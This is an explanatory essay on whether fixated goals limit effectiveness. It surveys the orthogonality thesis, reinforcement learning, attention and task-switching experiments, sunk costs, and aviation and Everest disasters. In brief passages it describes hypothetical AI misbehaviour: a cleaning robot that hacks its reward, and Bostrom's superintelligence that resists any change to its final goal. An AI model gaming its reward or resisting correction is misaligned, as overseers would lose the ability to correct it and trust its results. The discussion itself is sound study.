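# Do fixated goals limit real-world effectiveness in humans and machines?

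## What "fixated" can mean, and what would count as a limit

Goal fixation is the pursuit of one goal, target or plan at the expense of everything else. Psychologists study it in people, management researchers study it in firms, and computer scientists encounter it in programs that learn by raising a score. Whether it makes people less capable is an old practical question, and it now extends to machines because much of the debate about advanced AI concerns hypothetical systems with only one goal.

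The best known of these is the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

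Single-minded people are not usually like the paperclip maximizer. The founder who can talk only about her product tends to be the last to notice that customers have moved on. Some writers conclude that the paperclip maximizer is a confused idea, since anything so narrow would also be rather stupid. Others reply that a mind with a narrow goal need not be narrow itself. Bostrom warned against drawing conclusions about machines from people on this point, because humans have many competing drives and ideals and may have no single top goal.

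### Four things the word covers

Part of the difficulty is that "fixated" can mean several things. Suppose a doctor wants only one thing for its own sake, to end malaria, and nothing she learns and no amount of reflection will change that. She has a *fixed final goal*. But when her vaccine candidate fails its trial, she drops it the same week. She learns statistics, then mosquito genetics, then how to win over a finance minister, because each turns out to help. Her funder grades her on the number of patients she treats, but she mostly ignores that number because she knows it can rise while the disease spreads.

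A colleague with a moderate interest in malaria and a full life outside work has kept prescribing the same drug for years after the local parasites became resistant to it. He has a *fixed plan*, a means that someone keeps using after the evidence no longer supports it.

The clinic's manager gets a bonus for every bed net the clinic hands out, so he gives nets to families who already have plenty. He has a *single target*, one measured quantity that decides his reward. He can have this target without caring about nets. A technician searches a blood slide so intently for parasites that she misses the leukemia on it. She has *narrowed attention*, the failure to notice what does not bear on the current task, which may last only a few hours.

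Only the first of these people is obsessed with malaria, and she is the most flexible of them. An experiment on people like the technician is not evidence about people like the doctor until someone shows that wanting only one thing makes a person look at fewer things. This is easy to overlook because the four conditions often occur together in real people.

### Goals, means and measures

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it serves another goal. *General purpose intelligence*, a draft by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, calls these "terminal" and "interim" goals and illustrates the difference with a man who has a gun to his head. His final goal is not getting shot, so his instrumental goals become whatever the gunman wants, and he will put great effort into the smallest details of them. The gun has not changed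 his intelligence or abilities.

An agent whose final goal is fixed can still change its instrumental goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent normally has a reason to protect its final goals from change, since a future self with different goals would stop working toward the present ones. He added that this argument covers only final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns.

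Having a goal may require some flexibility about means. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, the published version of the draft, uses an informal test in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances presumably has ice cream among its goals. In this sense, a machine can "want" something without our settling whether it feels anything. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests a similar hallmark of goal-directed behavior, which is that goals combine with knowledge of the world to guide action flexibly. By that standard, the man who keeps prescribing the useless drug is no longer guided by his goal, so his problem is not that he is too devoted to it.

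Goals can also combine, so the phrase "one goal" is ambiguous. In the same paper's example, a runner who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury can combine these into the single goal of running it uninjured. A single final goal can therefore be complex. The paperclip case is striking because the goal is simple as well as single.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants, and most single targets are proxies. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of universities that judge scientists by their number of publications. These universities get more papers, but many are redundant or partial, and the average quality is probably lower. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law: the more people use an indicator as a target, the less reliably it measures what it stood for.

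Last, a *bounded agent* is one with limited time, memory, knowledge or computing power, which includes every known agent. Heylighen gives the example of a chatbot writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible answers, too many for any physical computer to compare. Bounded agents are usually contrasted with AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Armstrong describes AIXI as the best possible maximizer of whatever reward signal it is given, but it is impossible to compute. AIXI cannot suffer from narrowed attention because it has no resource limits and can consider every option. A bounded agent uses up some of its limited resources on each option it considers, so a proof that fixation would not harm AIXI settles little about machines that anyone could build.

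### Effective at whose goal?

*Effectiveness* means how well an agent achieves a stated goal in a varied and changing environment, so it depends heavily on whose goal is used. Heylighen retells a fable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which programmers build a superintelligence to maximize human happiness and it takes smiling faces as its measure of success. The easiest way to get smiling faces is to build tiny ones out of whatever matter is available, so it fills the universe with them. The machine is about as effective as an agent can be at achieving its own goal, but it fails totally at its designers' goal. Heylighen notes that critics have objected that reducing happiness to a count of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. The objection is reasonable, but only if the machine is judged by its designers' goal.

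Many definitions of intelligence use another standard, success across many goals. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they stress that coping with one fixed and known environment is not enough. Some of the definitions they collected in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) also require efficiency with limited resources, including time. The computer scientist Pei Wang, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), defines intelligence as adapting while short of knowledge and resources.

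A chess program achieves both its own goal and its designers' goal superbly, but it scores close to zero across many goals. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that it has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. The malaria doctor, by contrast, could work on polio, though she will never choose to on her own. If a donor offered to fund her malaria work in return, she would probably do it well. A fair test of breadth therefore has to measure what an agent could do if given a reason, as well as what it is inclined to do.

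A goal is *self-limiting* if pursuing it single-mindedly keeps the agent from becoming or staying highly capable. People disagree about whether a paperclip maximizer would be bad at making paperclips, though nobody disputes that it would serve human purposes badly.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known reason for thinking it would not be is the *orthogonality thesis*. In Bostrom's 2012 version, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have room for very complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

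Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis is false if taken literally. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other final goal. For agents that people could actually build, he defends an even weaker claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on their possible final goals.

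Later writers have split the thesis into strong and weak forms in different ways. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) define the strong form as the claim that nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any intelligence in every environment. Their weak form requires only that the two be compatible in some environment. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky's weak form is that a paperclip-making mind is possible. His strong form is that such a mind needs no special twist or defect, and that wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond working out how to make them.

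Yudkowsky explains this by imagining that aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to grow food. The strong form holds that if a mind paid to make paperclips can think clearly about making them, a mind that simply wants them can do so at least as well. He says this would be false if an agent that wanted paperclips had to be somewhat dim, so as not to notice how pointless its goal was.

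All of these versions are claims about which minds are possible, not forecasts of which will exist. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis says most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, not that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Yudkowsky describes it as a statement about the space of possible designs that implies nothing about what researchers will want to build. One can accept every version and still wonder, as the essay *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* does, why a mind with a fixed goal would arise.

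### Two ways a narrow goal might limit its owner

The claim that narrow goals are self-limiting comes in two forms, and they need different evidence.

One is about how the agent thinks. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, wrote that forcing a person's creativity "into a monomaniacal channel" impairs it "in regard to overcoming unforeseen difficulties", and he counts any artificial mind that can create new explanations as a person. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's search more tightly to lines of play likely to lead to an unchangeable goal. That works for a fixed goal under fixed constraints, but he thinks it is exactly wrong for a mind that has to look for better goals under constraints it does not yet know.

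Heylighen goes further. He predicts that forcing a language model to maximize one quantity would make it less creative and less adaptive "even towards achieving its overarching objective". A defender of the orthogonality thesis cannot dismiss this, because the agent would be failing at its own goal. Neither writer reports an experiment, though, and both move rather quickly from a fixed final goal to narrowed attention. One of Heylighen's reasons is that the model would rule out in advance any line of thought that did not contribute directly to its measure, but the malaria doctor does not do this. Heylighen's more serious argument is that an agent without many learned values to tell it what is relevant would be overwhelmed by options. This argument does not assume that a fixed goal narrows attention.

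The other form is about whether such agents last. A fixated agent might think perfectly well and still disappear because trainers prefer something else, overseers switch it off or rivals beat it. The forum post *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* mixes the two forms by arguing that a goal the machine cannot question caps its intelligence, and that an army of such robots would therefore generally lose to an army of truly general ones. A commenter replied that most people use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to solve many problems in many environments, and that a system could have that ability without being able to doubt its final goal.

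Either form can occur without the other. Chess programs do very narrow "thinking", but they have flourished because people like having them. People might quickly shut down a brilliant machine if it announced plans to use the world's steel for its own goal.

### How a program learns from reward

Much of the evidence about machines comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called its *reward*. For example, a cleaning robot might get a point for each gram of dust it picks up. At each step it receives some information about its situation, acts, and gets a reward, which may be zero. Its *policy* is the rule that turns situations into actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely. The aim is usually to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards counting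 for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number a little below one. With γ at 0.9, ten points three steps away are worth 7.29 now. The robot also has to spend some time on *exploration*, which means trying actions to learn their effects, even if it gets less reward in the meantime. If it always returns to the same dusty hallway, it may never find the far dustier workshop, and it will stay at a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. It may also discover that it can tip out its bag and collect the same dust again. Scoring well on the reward without doing what the designers intended is called *reward hacking*. Developers train language models in the same way, after a first stage of learning to predict text. The actions are then pieces of text, and the reward comes from human ratings or automatic checks.

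Some researchers hold nearly the opposite of the self-limiting claim. David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021 that maximizing even a simple reward, in a rich enough environment, may be enough for general intelligence to emerge. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), notes that this closely resembles the paperclip story and questions whether the idea helps anyone build such a system, because describing a squirrel as a maximizer of "survival" doesn't give an engineer a reward signal that would produce a squirrel.

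A numerical reward is a single target in the same sense as the bed-net bonus. Training pushes the reward up, but the trained program need not end up pursuing it, just as the manager need not want nets.

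## How holding a goal narrows attention and makes switching costly

The technician who searched a blood slide for parasites and missed the leukemia made a kind of mistake that psychologists can reproduce in about a minute. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black, and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game, in full view for about five seconds. Of the 192 viewers, 46% noticed nothing unusual. In another version, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and half the viewers still missed it.

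Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, when people fail to see something in plain view because they are attending to something else. The counting seems to have caused it. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of the people counting the black team's passes saw it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's, who were presumably ignoring anything dark. People also missed more when they had to keep separate totals for bounced passes and passes through the air.

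None of these viewers cared about basketball passes, so the experiment shows how a task affects perception while someone is doing it, but not how years of devotion to a goal affect it.

### How a goal filters everything else

The usual explanation starts with *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep active at once. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes cognitive control as keeping goals and task demands in working memory and using them to guide other thinking.

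In the Stroop test, someone sees the word "green" in red ink and has to name the color of the ink. The word and the ink both start to trigger an answer, but "green" is stronger at first because adults have far more practice reading words than naming ink colors. Holding the instruction "name the ink" in working memory strengthens the signal from the color and weakens the signal from the word, until "red" becomes the stronger answer. If the instruction fades, the person reads the word aloud.

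*Goal shielding* is the protection of the current goal from competing goals. According to *Stability and flexibility in cognitive control* (Serrien and O'Regan, 2019), strong shielding helps people persist, but it makes them slower to adapt and more prone to perseveration, which means continuing with a response after it has stopped being correct. With weak shielding, people switch more easily but are also easier to distract.

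In *Forgetting All Else*, James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski (2002) reminded participants of one goal they already had, then timed their responses to words for their other goals. The reminder slowed those responses, especially in people who were more committed to the first goal. This is about the closest this literature comes to evidence that commitment itself narrows attention.

The narrowing was selective, however. People suppressed other goals less when those goals would help with the first one, so this kind of shielding should mostly let the malaria doctor learn her statistics. They suppressed other goals more when those goals were alternative ways of serving the same larger purpose. This is more worrying for the doctor, because while she is absorbed in her vaccine, she may be most likely to push aside other ways of ending malaria.

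### Familiar solutions that block better ones

People can also get stuck on a method. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Abraham Luchins (1942) asked people to measure out a certain amount of water using three imaginary jars. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). Luchins gave people several problems in a row that this method solved, and then some that had a much shorter solution.

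| Jars A, B, C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

On the second problem in the table, most people with the earlier practice used the long recipe, although filling A and pouring off C once is enough. The recipe fails on the third problem, and *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) recounts that many participants said this problem had no solution. A control group without the practice problems solved it easily. When a familiar solution blocks a better one, psychologists call the effect *Einstellung*, German for roughly "mental set". Luchins could weaken it by having people write "Don't be blind" on their papers, so they had not lost the ability to find the short solution.

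Experts can also fixate on familiar methods. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave chess players positions with a well-known winning method and a better but less familiar one. Many strong players missed the better one. The familiar method lowered their performance to that of players three standard deviations weaker, a huge gap in chess. The effect was smaller in stronger players.

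In a companion study, *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked the eye movements of expert players looking for the fastest checkmate. The players found a familiar five-move checkmate and missed a three-move one. They said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. Other experts found the three-move checkmate when the researchers changed the position so that the familiar one no longer worked.

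Sheridan and Reingold then tested what happens when the familiar idea is bad. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices, all active players, up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of several positions. Each of the four test positions resembled a well-known checkmate, but a defending piece prevented it. In one, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and eight experts and eight novices chose it. In the other three, the familiar-looking move was a blunder, and every expert and most novices avoided it.

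The experts had noticed the familiar move in those three positions. Across all four positions, they looked at the relevant corner of the board within about 0.4 seconds on average, faster than the novices. Both groups gradually looked elsewhere when the move was a blunder, but when it was only second-best, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout.

Only one position had a familiar move that was good but not best, so the comparison depends partly on that position, though the result is consistent with the others. All these players wanted to win, and there is no sign that wanting it less would have helped them find the better move. Their desire to win is probably what made them check the familiar move and reject it when it lost. They were more at risk of missing the better move when the familiar one worked well enough to pass that check. The man who keeps prescribing a useless drug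 has a different problem, since his method would no longer pass.

### Valleys, switch costs and card sorting

Many psychologists picture a task or goal in working memory as a valley in a landscape, and the state of the mind as a ball that rolls downhill until it settles in a valley. Modelers call these valleys *attractors*, or basins. Mayr and Grätz (2024) explain in *Does cognitive control have a general stability/flexibility tradeoff problem?* that in this model, stronger control over a task means a deeper basin, which takes more energy to leave.

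Distractions and random activity in the brain jostle the ball. In the simplest versions of the model, the chance that jostling carries it over a ridge of height *h* is roughly proportional to e^(−h/n), where *n* is the strength of the jostling. If *n* is 1, raising the ridge from 2 to 4 makes an accidental escape about seven times less likely, because e^(−2) is about 0.135 and e^(−4) is about 0.018. Anyone who wants to change task deliberately must also get over the higher ridge. *Psychiatric Illnesses as Disorders of Network Dynamics* (2018) describes problems at both extremes, with basins so deep that the system gets stuck in them or so flat that it cannot keep hold of a goal at all.

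Simulated neural networks can show the same pattern. Musslick, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints associated with cognitive control and the stability-flexibility dilemma*, found that applying more control to a task makes the network's representation of it more active, but also makes that activity persist into the next task. They suggest this may be why there is a limit to how hard people can concentrate. When tasks change often, it can be better not to commit fully to any of them.

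*A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022) reports a simulation in which strong control hurt the network's performance when different kinds of trial alternated. Turning the control signal down removed this problem, and the network still did well when trials of one kind came in long blocks. But with no control at all, learning in one block overwrote what the network had learned in earlier ones, so an intermediate level of control worked best.

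Researchers usually estimate how hard it is for people to leave a task from the *switch cost*, which is how much slower or less accurate people are after changing tasks than after repeating one. In *Gearshift Fellowship* (2025), people played a computer game in which a cue showed them which feature of a code to use. Right after the rule changed, players took 525 milliseconds longer to respond and were 14 percentage points less accurate. Players under more stress tended to have larger switch costs, mostly because they applied the old rule in the new situation.

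Warning people before a switch helps, but Stephen Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) concluded that preparation does not eliminate the switching cost. Mendl, Bratzke and Dreisbach's *Task switching promotes switch readiness* describes a common explanation, that the previous task stays partly active and interferes with the new one. This would explain why, in the Stroop test, people often have more trouble switching from naming ink colors to reading words than the reverse, even though reading is far easier. Naming the ink color requires strong shielding against the word, and that shielding persists when people switch to reading.

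Switch costs are weak evidence about fixation in ordinary life, because a half-second delay is far less serious than a wasted career. The Wisconsin card sorting test is a bit closer to ordinary life, because nobody announces the change. The cards show symbols that differ in color, shape and number, and the person has to work out the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. The main sign of rigidity is how many cards the person keeps sorting by the old rule. Brenda Milner (1963), in *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, found that patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes made many of these errors.

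Card sorting and switching on cue don't seem to measure the same trait. In *Set-shifting and task-switching make differential contributions to divergent thinking in adolescence*, Fischer, Kalaivanan and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of test to 344 students in Singapore, who also had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Students who did well at card sorting had more ideas and more original ones, while those who did well at switching on cue had ideas that were less original. Fischer and colleagues suggest that quick switching may cut short the exploration that original ideas need. This is only a correlation among 13-year-olds, but it is a reason to distrust general claims that flexible people think better.

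### When people hold a goal too loosely

Behavior that looks rigid can also come from holding a goal too weakly. In *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe* (1996), John Duncan and colleagues showed people two streams of letters and digits, one on each side of a screen, and asked them to read aloud the letters on one side. Near the end of each run, a plus sign appeared if they should now read from the right, or a minus sign if they should read from the left. Some people ignored the sign and kept reading the same side, even though they could state the rule. Duncan called this *goal neglect*. It was common among patients with frontal lobe damage and healthy people with low scores on reasoning tests, and rare among everyone else.

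The instruction to act on the symbol no longer guided what these people did. They weren't especially attached to the left side of the screen, though someone who saw only their behavior would probably call them stuck. Errors on the card test are ambiguous in the same way, since a patient who keeps sorting by color may be fixated on color or may have lost track of the goal of finding the current rule. Held, Goris and Braem (2026), in *Balancing Cognitive Flexibility and Stability*, mention a related criticism, that the card test measures other mental abilities along with flexibility.

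Holding a goal also seems to matter more for general ability than switching does. In *Not All Executive Functions Are Related to Intelligence* (2006), Naomi Friedman, Akira Miyake and colleagues found that people who were good at updating their working memory tended to score well on intelligence tests. Skill at switching was only weakly related to intelligence once the researchers controlled for what the abilities had in common. Miyake and Friedman later argued, in *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions* (2012), that this common part is mainly the ability to keep a goal in mind and use it to guide thinking.

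These are correlations, and the switching tests give people a cue for when to switch and what to switch to, which makes switching easier. Outside the laboratory, the hard part is often noticing that a switch is due, and a person needs to keep the larger goal in mind to do that. The malaria doctor can see that her vaccine has failed because she is still comparing its results with that goal.

### Do firmness and flexibility trade off?

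On the older view, holding a goal firmly and changing it readily are opposite ends of one scale, so people can gain one only by giving up some of the other. The picture of valleys seems to require this trade-off, and some findings fit it. Mayr and Grätz report that switch costs are larger right after a trial in which two tasks conflicted, supposedly because the conflict made people shield the current task more strongly. A good mood also seems to make people both more flexible and more easily distracted.

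Raphael Geddert and Tobias Egner challenged the older view in *No Need to Choose* (2022). In this kind of experiment, people might sort colored shapes, sometimes by color and sometimes by shape, pressing the left key for red or triangle and the right key for blue or square. A red triangle calls for the left key under either rule. A red square calls for the left key under the color rule but the right key under the shape rule, and people respond to it more slowly. The extra time measures how much the unused rule interferes, so less extra time suggests better shielding.

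Geddert and Egner varied how often the task changed and, separately, how often the two rules conflicted. Frequent changes reduced only the switch cost, and frequent conflicts reduced only interference. If switching and shielding were on a single scale, frequent changes should also have made people worse at shielding. Huang and Egner (2026), in *Independent Regulation of Cognitive Stability and Flexibility in Visual Search*, found the same pattern when people searched a display for an item that stood out by its size or brightness. Frequent conflicts cut interference from 260 to 113 milliseconds and frequent switches cut the switch cost from 121 to 61 milliseconds, with neither affecting the other measure.

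In *Task-control adaptation in task switching*, Moretti and Koch (2025) object to the measure because the delay on a red square may arise after someone has settled on the right task and is only choosing a key. To measure confusion between the tasks themselves, they compare items that fit both tasks but call for the same key, like the red triangle, with items that fit only one task, like a colorless triangle. In all their datasets, switch costs were larger in blocks where most items fit both tasks, as the older view predicts. Moretti and Koch add that this result need not contradict Geddert and Egner, who had said only that firmness and flexibility do not always trade off.

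Money can produce a trade-off even with the measure that Moretti and Koch criticize. In *Something's Gotta Give*, Mathews, Braem and colleagues (2026) offered people either 1 cent or 10 cents for good performance, in two experiments with about 60 participants each. The larger reward made people better at switching but worse at ignoring the other rule. The gain in flexibility is a little surprising, since one might expect higher stakes to make people concentrate harder on the current task.

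Geddert and Egner (2024), in *Contextual control demands determine whether stability and flexibility trade off*, found that firmness and flexibility traded off mainly in situations that encouraged only one of them. When the situation called for both, people could manage both. Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference*, then compared mathematical models of the behavior. The models reproduced the main patterns only when they put firmness and flexibility on separate scales instead of a single one. The best model let the two scales affect each other, in ways that depended on the person and the situation.

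Mayr and Grätz doubt that leftover activity from the last task explains even the classic results. In one experiment from their laboratory, people did long blocks of an easy task or a hard one, interrupted by unrelated arithmetic problems. They had more trouble returning to the easy task than to the hard one, even though they had not just switched from the hard one. People who had never done the hard task did not show this pattern. The interference therefore seems to come from long-term memories of a competing task rather than from a general setting for how flexible the mind is.

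One proposal is to think of tasks as places on a map instead of valleys. A sharper map makes each place easier to tell from its neighbors and easier to find again, so stronger control can help with both staying and switching. An eye-tracking study supports this. People were better at switching at moments when they also kept their eyes off items belonging to the other task.

The valley picture may still hold in a modified form. In *Separating Stability and Flexibility in Task Switching via Attractor-Landscape Geometry*, Yu-Chin, Hélie and Chen (2026) distinguish the steepness of a valley's sides near the bottom, which determines how quickly the ball rolls back after a nudge, from the height of the ridge, which determines how hard the valley is to leave. A valley can have steep sides and a low ridge. They have fitted such a model to people's reaction times but have yet to test whether it explains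 the differences between people.

This dispute matters for machines because the older view, if it held everywhere, would give the self-limiting claim a mechanism. The more firmly any mind held a goal, the harder it would be for that mind to change course, and an unchangeable goal would be the extreme case. The recent experiments don't support such a general rule. They also didn't require anyone to give up a final goal. Participants followed instructions like "sort by color" and dropped them a few seconds later, so the results are relevant to how the malaria doctor switches between tasks in an afternoon.

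People can also learn how flexible to be. Held and colleagues gave 412 people larger rewards for doing well either when the task changed or when it repeated. When participants could later choose their own tasks, those who had been rewarded more for switching switched more often. The researchers then reversed the rewards, and people had trouble unlearning their preference.

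## Persisting with a plan after it has stopped working

The malaria doctor gave up her vaccine candidate within a week of its failed trial, while her colleague has prescribed a useless drug for years. Plenty of good plans look bad halfway through, so these cases don't show that people should give up more readily. It is hard to know how likely success has to be to make carrying on worthwhile.

### A rule for carrying on

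The usual rule in economics is to continue only if p × V > c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of succeeding, and c is the cost from now on, including the value of whatever else the person could do with the time and money. The rule leaves out what they have already spent, because they can't get it back whether or not they continue.

Suppose a working vaccine would be worth 100 to the doctor and finishing it would cost another 30. If she thinks the chance of success is 0.6, continuing is worth 60 on average, which is more than it costs, so she should go on. If bad results lower her estimate to 0.2, continuing is worth only 20, so she should stop. The break-even point is 0.3. A working vaccine would still be worth 100 to her, so she can give up this plan without caring any less about malaria.

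Now suppose she has already spent 70 and lets this *sunk cost* influence her. She feels that success would be worth the usual 100 plus the relief of not having wasted 70.

| Chance of success | Net value, ignoring the 70 | Net value, counting the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +30 | +72 |
| 0.4 | +10 | +38 |
| 0.3 | 0 | +21 |
| 0.2 | −10 | +4 |

With a 0.2 chance of success, she now continues when she should stop. If she spends the 30 and fails, she will have 100 to redeem, and an identical attempt will look even better to her, at 0.2 × 200 − 30 = 10. Investing more and more in a failing course of action like this is called *escalation of commitment*.

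Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer showed the effect of past spending in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) by giving discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets. Those who paid full price went to about four of the first five plays, and those with discounts went to about three. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students divided research money between two divisions of an imaginary company. Students who had picked a division themselves and then learned it was doing badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Those who learned that someone else's pick was doing badly gave it about $9 million. Both groups had the same goal, so wanting the company to succeed doesn't explain the difference.

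Feeling close to the goal is harder to judge, because being close can be a good reason to continue. If finishing would cost only 10 more, a 0.2 chance of success is enough to justify it. The feeling is a mistake when most of the cost still lies ahead, or when it raises the estimate of p. If the doctor raises her estimate from 0.2 to 0.4 because she feels close, she will carry on.

She may also be able to buy a test before deciding whether to continue. If a test costing 5 could show for certain whether the vaccine will work, she should buy it even if the chance of success is only 0.2. She would go on to gain 70 one time in five, an average of 14, which is more than the test costs.

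In all these cases, a person can make the mistake while wanting the goal as much as before. *Grit* (Paul and Morton, 2016) focuses on people who abandon a pursuit while still valuing it about as much as ever, and argues that perseverance depends largely on how someone judges the chance of success.

### Pilots and climbers who pressed on

When a crew continues with a plan that has stopped working, pilots call it "press-on-itis" and researchers call it *plan continuation bias*. Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, who studied airline accidents at NASA, described a case in a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation.

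On June 1, 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 was approaching Little Rock, Arkansas, when the pilots saw lightning and found a storm on their radar. They couldn't yet tell whether they would land before it reached the airport. Controllers then repeatedly reported shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and low visibility. The crew accepted a different runway to suit the wind, tried a visual approach to land sooner, and switched to an instrument approach as the weather got worse.

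The pilots had been awake for more than 16 hours. In the rush, they forgot to arm the spoilers, the wing panels that help a plane brake after landing, and they didn't finish the checklist that would have caught the mistake. Seconds before landing, rain hid the runway and the captain said, "I can't see it." The runway reappeared, and he continued. The first officer thought about telling him to go around (climb away and try again), but if he said it, he said it too softly for anyone to hear. The plane left the runway at high speed and crashed into the supports of the approach lights at the far end. Eleven people died, including the captain.

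This crew changed the runway and the type of approach, but each change preserved the plan to land on that attempt. Their goal was presumably to get everyone safely on the ground, and a go-around would have served that goal better.

Berman and Dismukes found plan continuation bias in at least nine of the 19 accidents they studied. They attribute it partly to narrowed attention. Crews learned of problems a little at a time, and people who expect a storm to stay away are less likely to notice signs that it has arrived. Stress, fatigue and a growing workload then leave little capacity to ask whether the plan will still work. Experience can make the bias worse, since pilots who break the rules usually land safely and gradually accept more risk. A go-around is also certain to use extra time and fuel, while a crash is very unlikely on any one landing.

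Such decisions are hard to judge fairly once we know how they ended. *The Limits of Expertise* (Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos, 2006) covers the 19 accidents in the United States between 1991 and 2000 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. The sample leaves out crews who pressed on and landed without trouble, so it can't show how often pressing on is a mistake. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, cite an official finding that crews made faulty tactical decisions in 25 of 37 accidents involving crew behavior, but they warn that a bad outcome is not a reliable sign of a bad decision. To limit hindsight, Dismukes and colleagues asked why any crew that knew only what these pilots knew might have made the same errors. They concluded that almost all experienced pilots would have been vulnerable.

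One remedy is to decide in advance when to stop. Climbers on Everest set a turnaround time, when they will head down even if the summit is close. This way, they make the decision before they are exhausted and short of oxygen. In May 1996, several climbers kept going past their turnaround time, a storm caught them on the way down, and eight people died.

The management researcher Christopher Kayes made this disaster his main example of what he calls destructive goal pursuit. His *Teamwork* (2006) describes how pleasant weather and the euphoria of breathing bottled oxygen make a turnaround time easy to ignore. *Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, summarizes him as arguing that two expedition leaders, Rob Hall and Scott Fischer, identified so closely with reaching the summit that their risky decisions killed them and six of their clients. That summary is too simple, because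 the dead came from three expeditions and, according to a review of Kayes's book *Destructive Goal Pursuit*, the weather also contributed.

Kayes's warning signs of a fixated leader include defining goals narrowly, associating them with destiny and trying to save face. Plenty of leaders who got everyone home would probably show these signs too, even though the signs sound convincing after a disaster. Burnette, Pollack and Forsyth (2011), in *Leadership in extreme contexts*, attribute the same deaths to groupthink, while Elmes and Barry (1999), in *Deliverance, Denial, and the Death Zone*, point to narcissism and to changes in high-altitude climbing. A single event isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Roberto, in *Lessons from Everest*, adds that blaming individual error is itself a bias, since it lets ambitious observers believe they would have done better.

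Roberto (2016) recounts in *20 years later mount everest tragedy* that Ed Viesturs and David Breashears turned around while Hall's and Fischer's teams continued up Everest, and that the two men later helped rescue the survivors. Viesturs and Breashears reached the summit later that month. They still wanted to climb Everest when they turned back, which shows that people can abandon a plan without giving up its goal.

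### Grit and knowing when to quit

*Grit* is the psychologist Angela Duckworth's term for passion and effort sustained over years. Gale Lucas and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether gritty people persist when they shouldn't. Participants first rated themselves on statements such as "I finish whatever I begin" (USC, *If the going gets tough, when should the tough give up?*, 2015).

In one experiment, 426 undergraduates had 20 minutes to solve anagrams, and solving more gave them a better chance of winning money. Some of the anagrams had no solution, so the best strategy was to skip the hard ones. Grittier students tended to get stuck on them and often missed the chance of more money. In another experiment, a rigged computer game made some players fall behind, and grittier players tried harder when they were losing. According to Government Executive (2015), they were also more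 likely to keep playing a losing game at the risk of leaving with nothing, and they solved no more math problems than other people despite feeling more optimistic.

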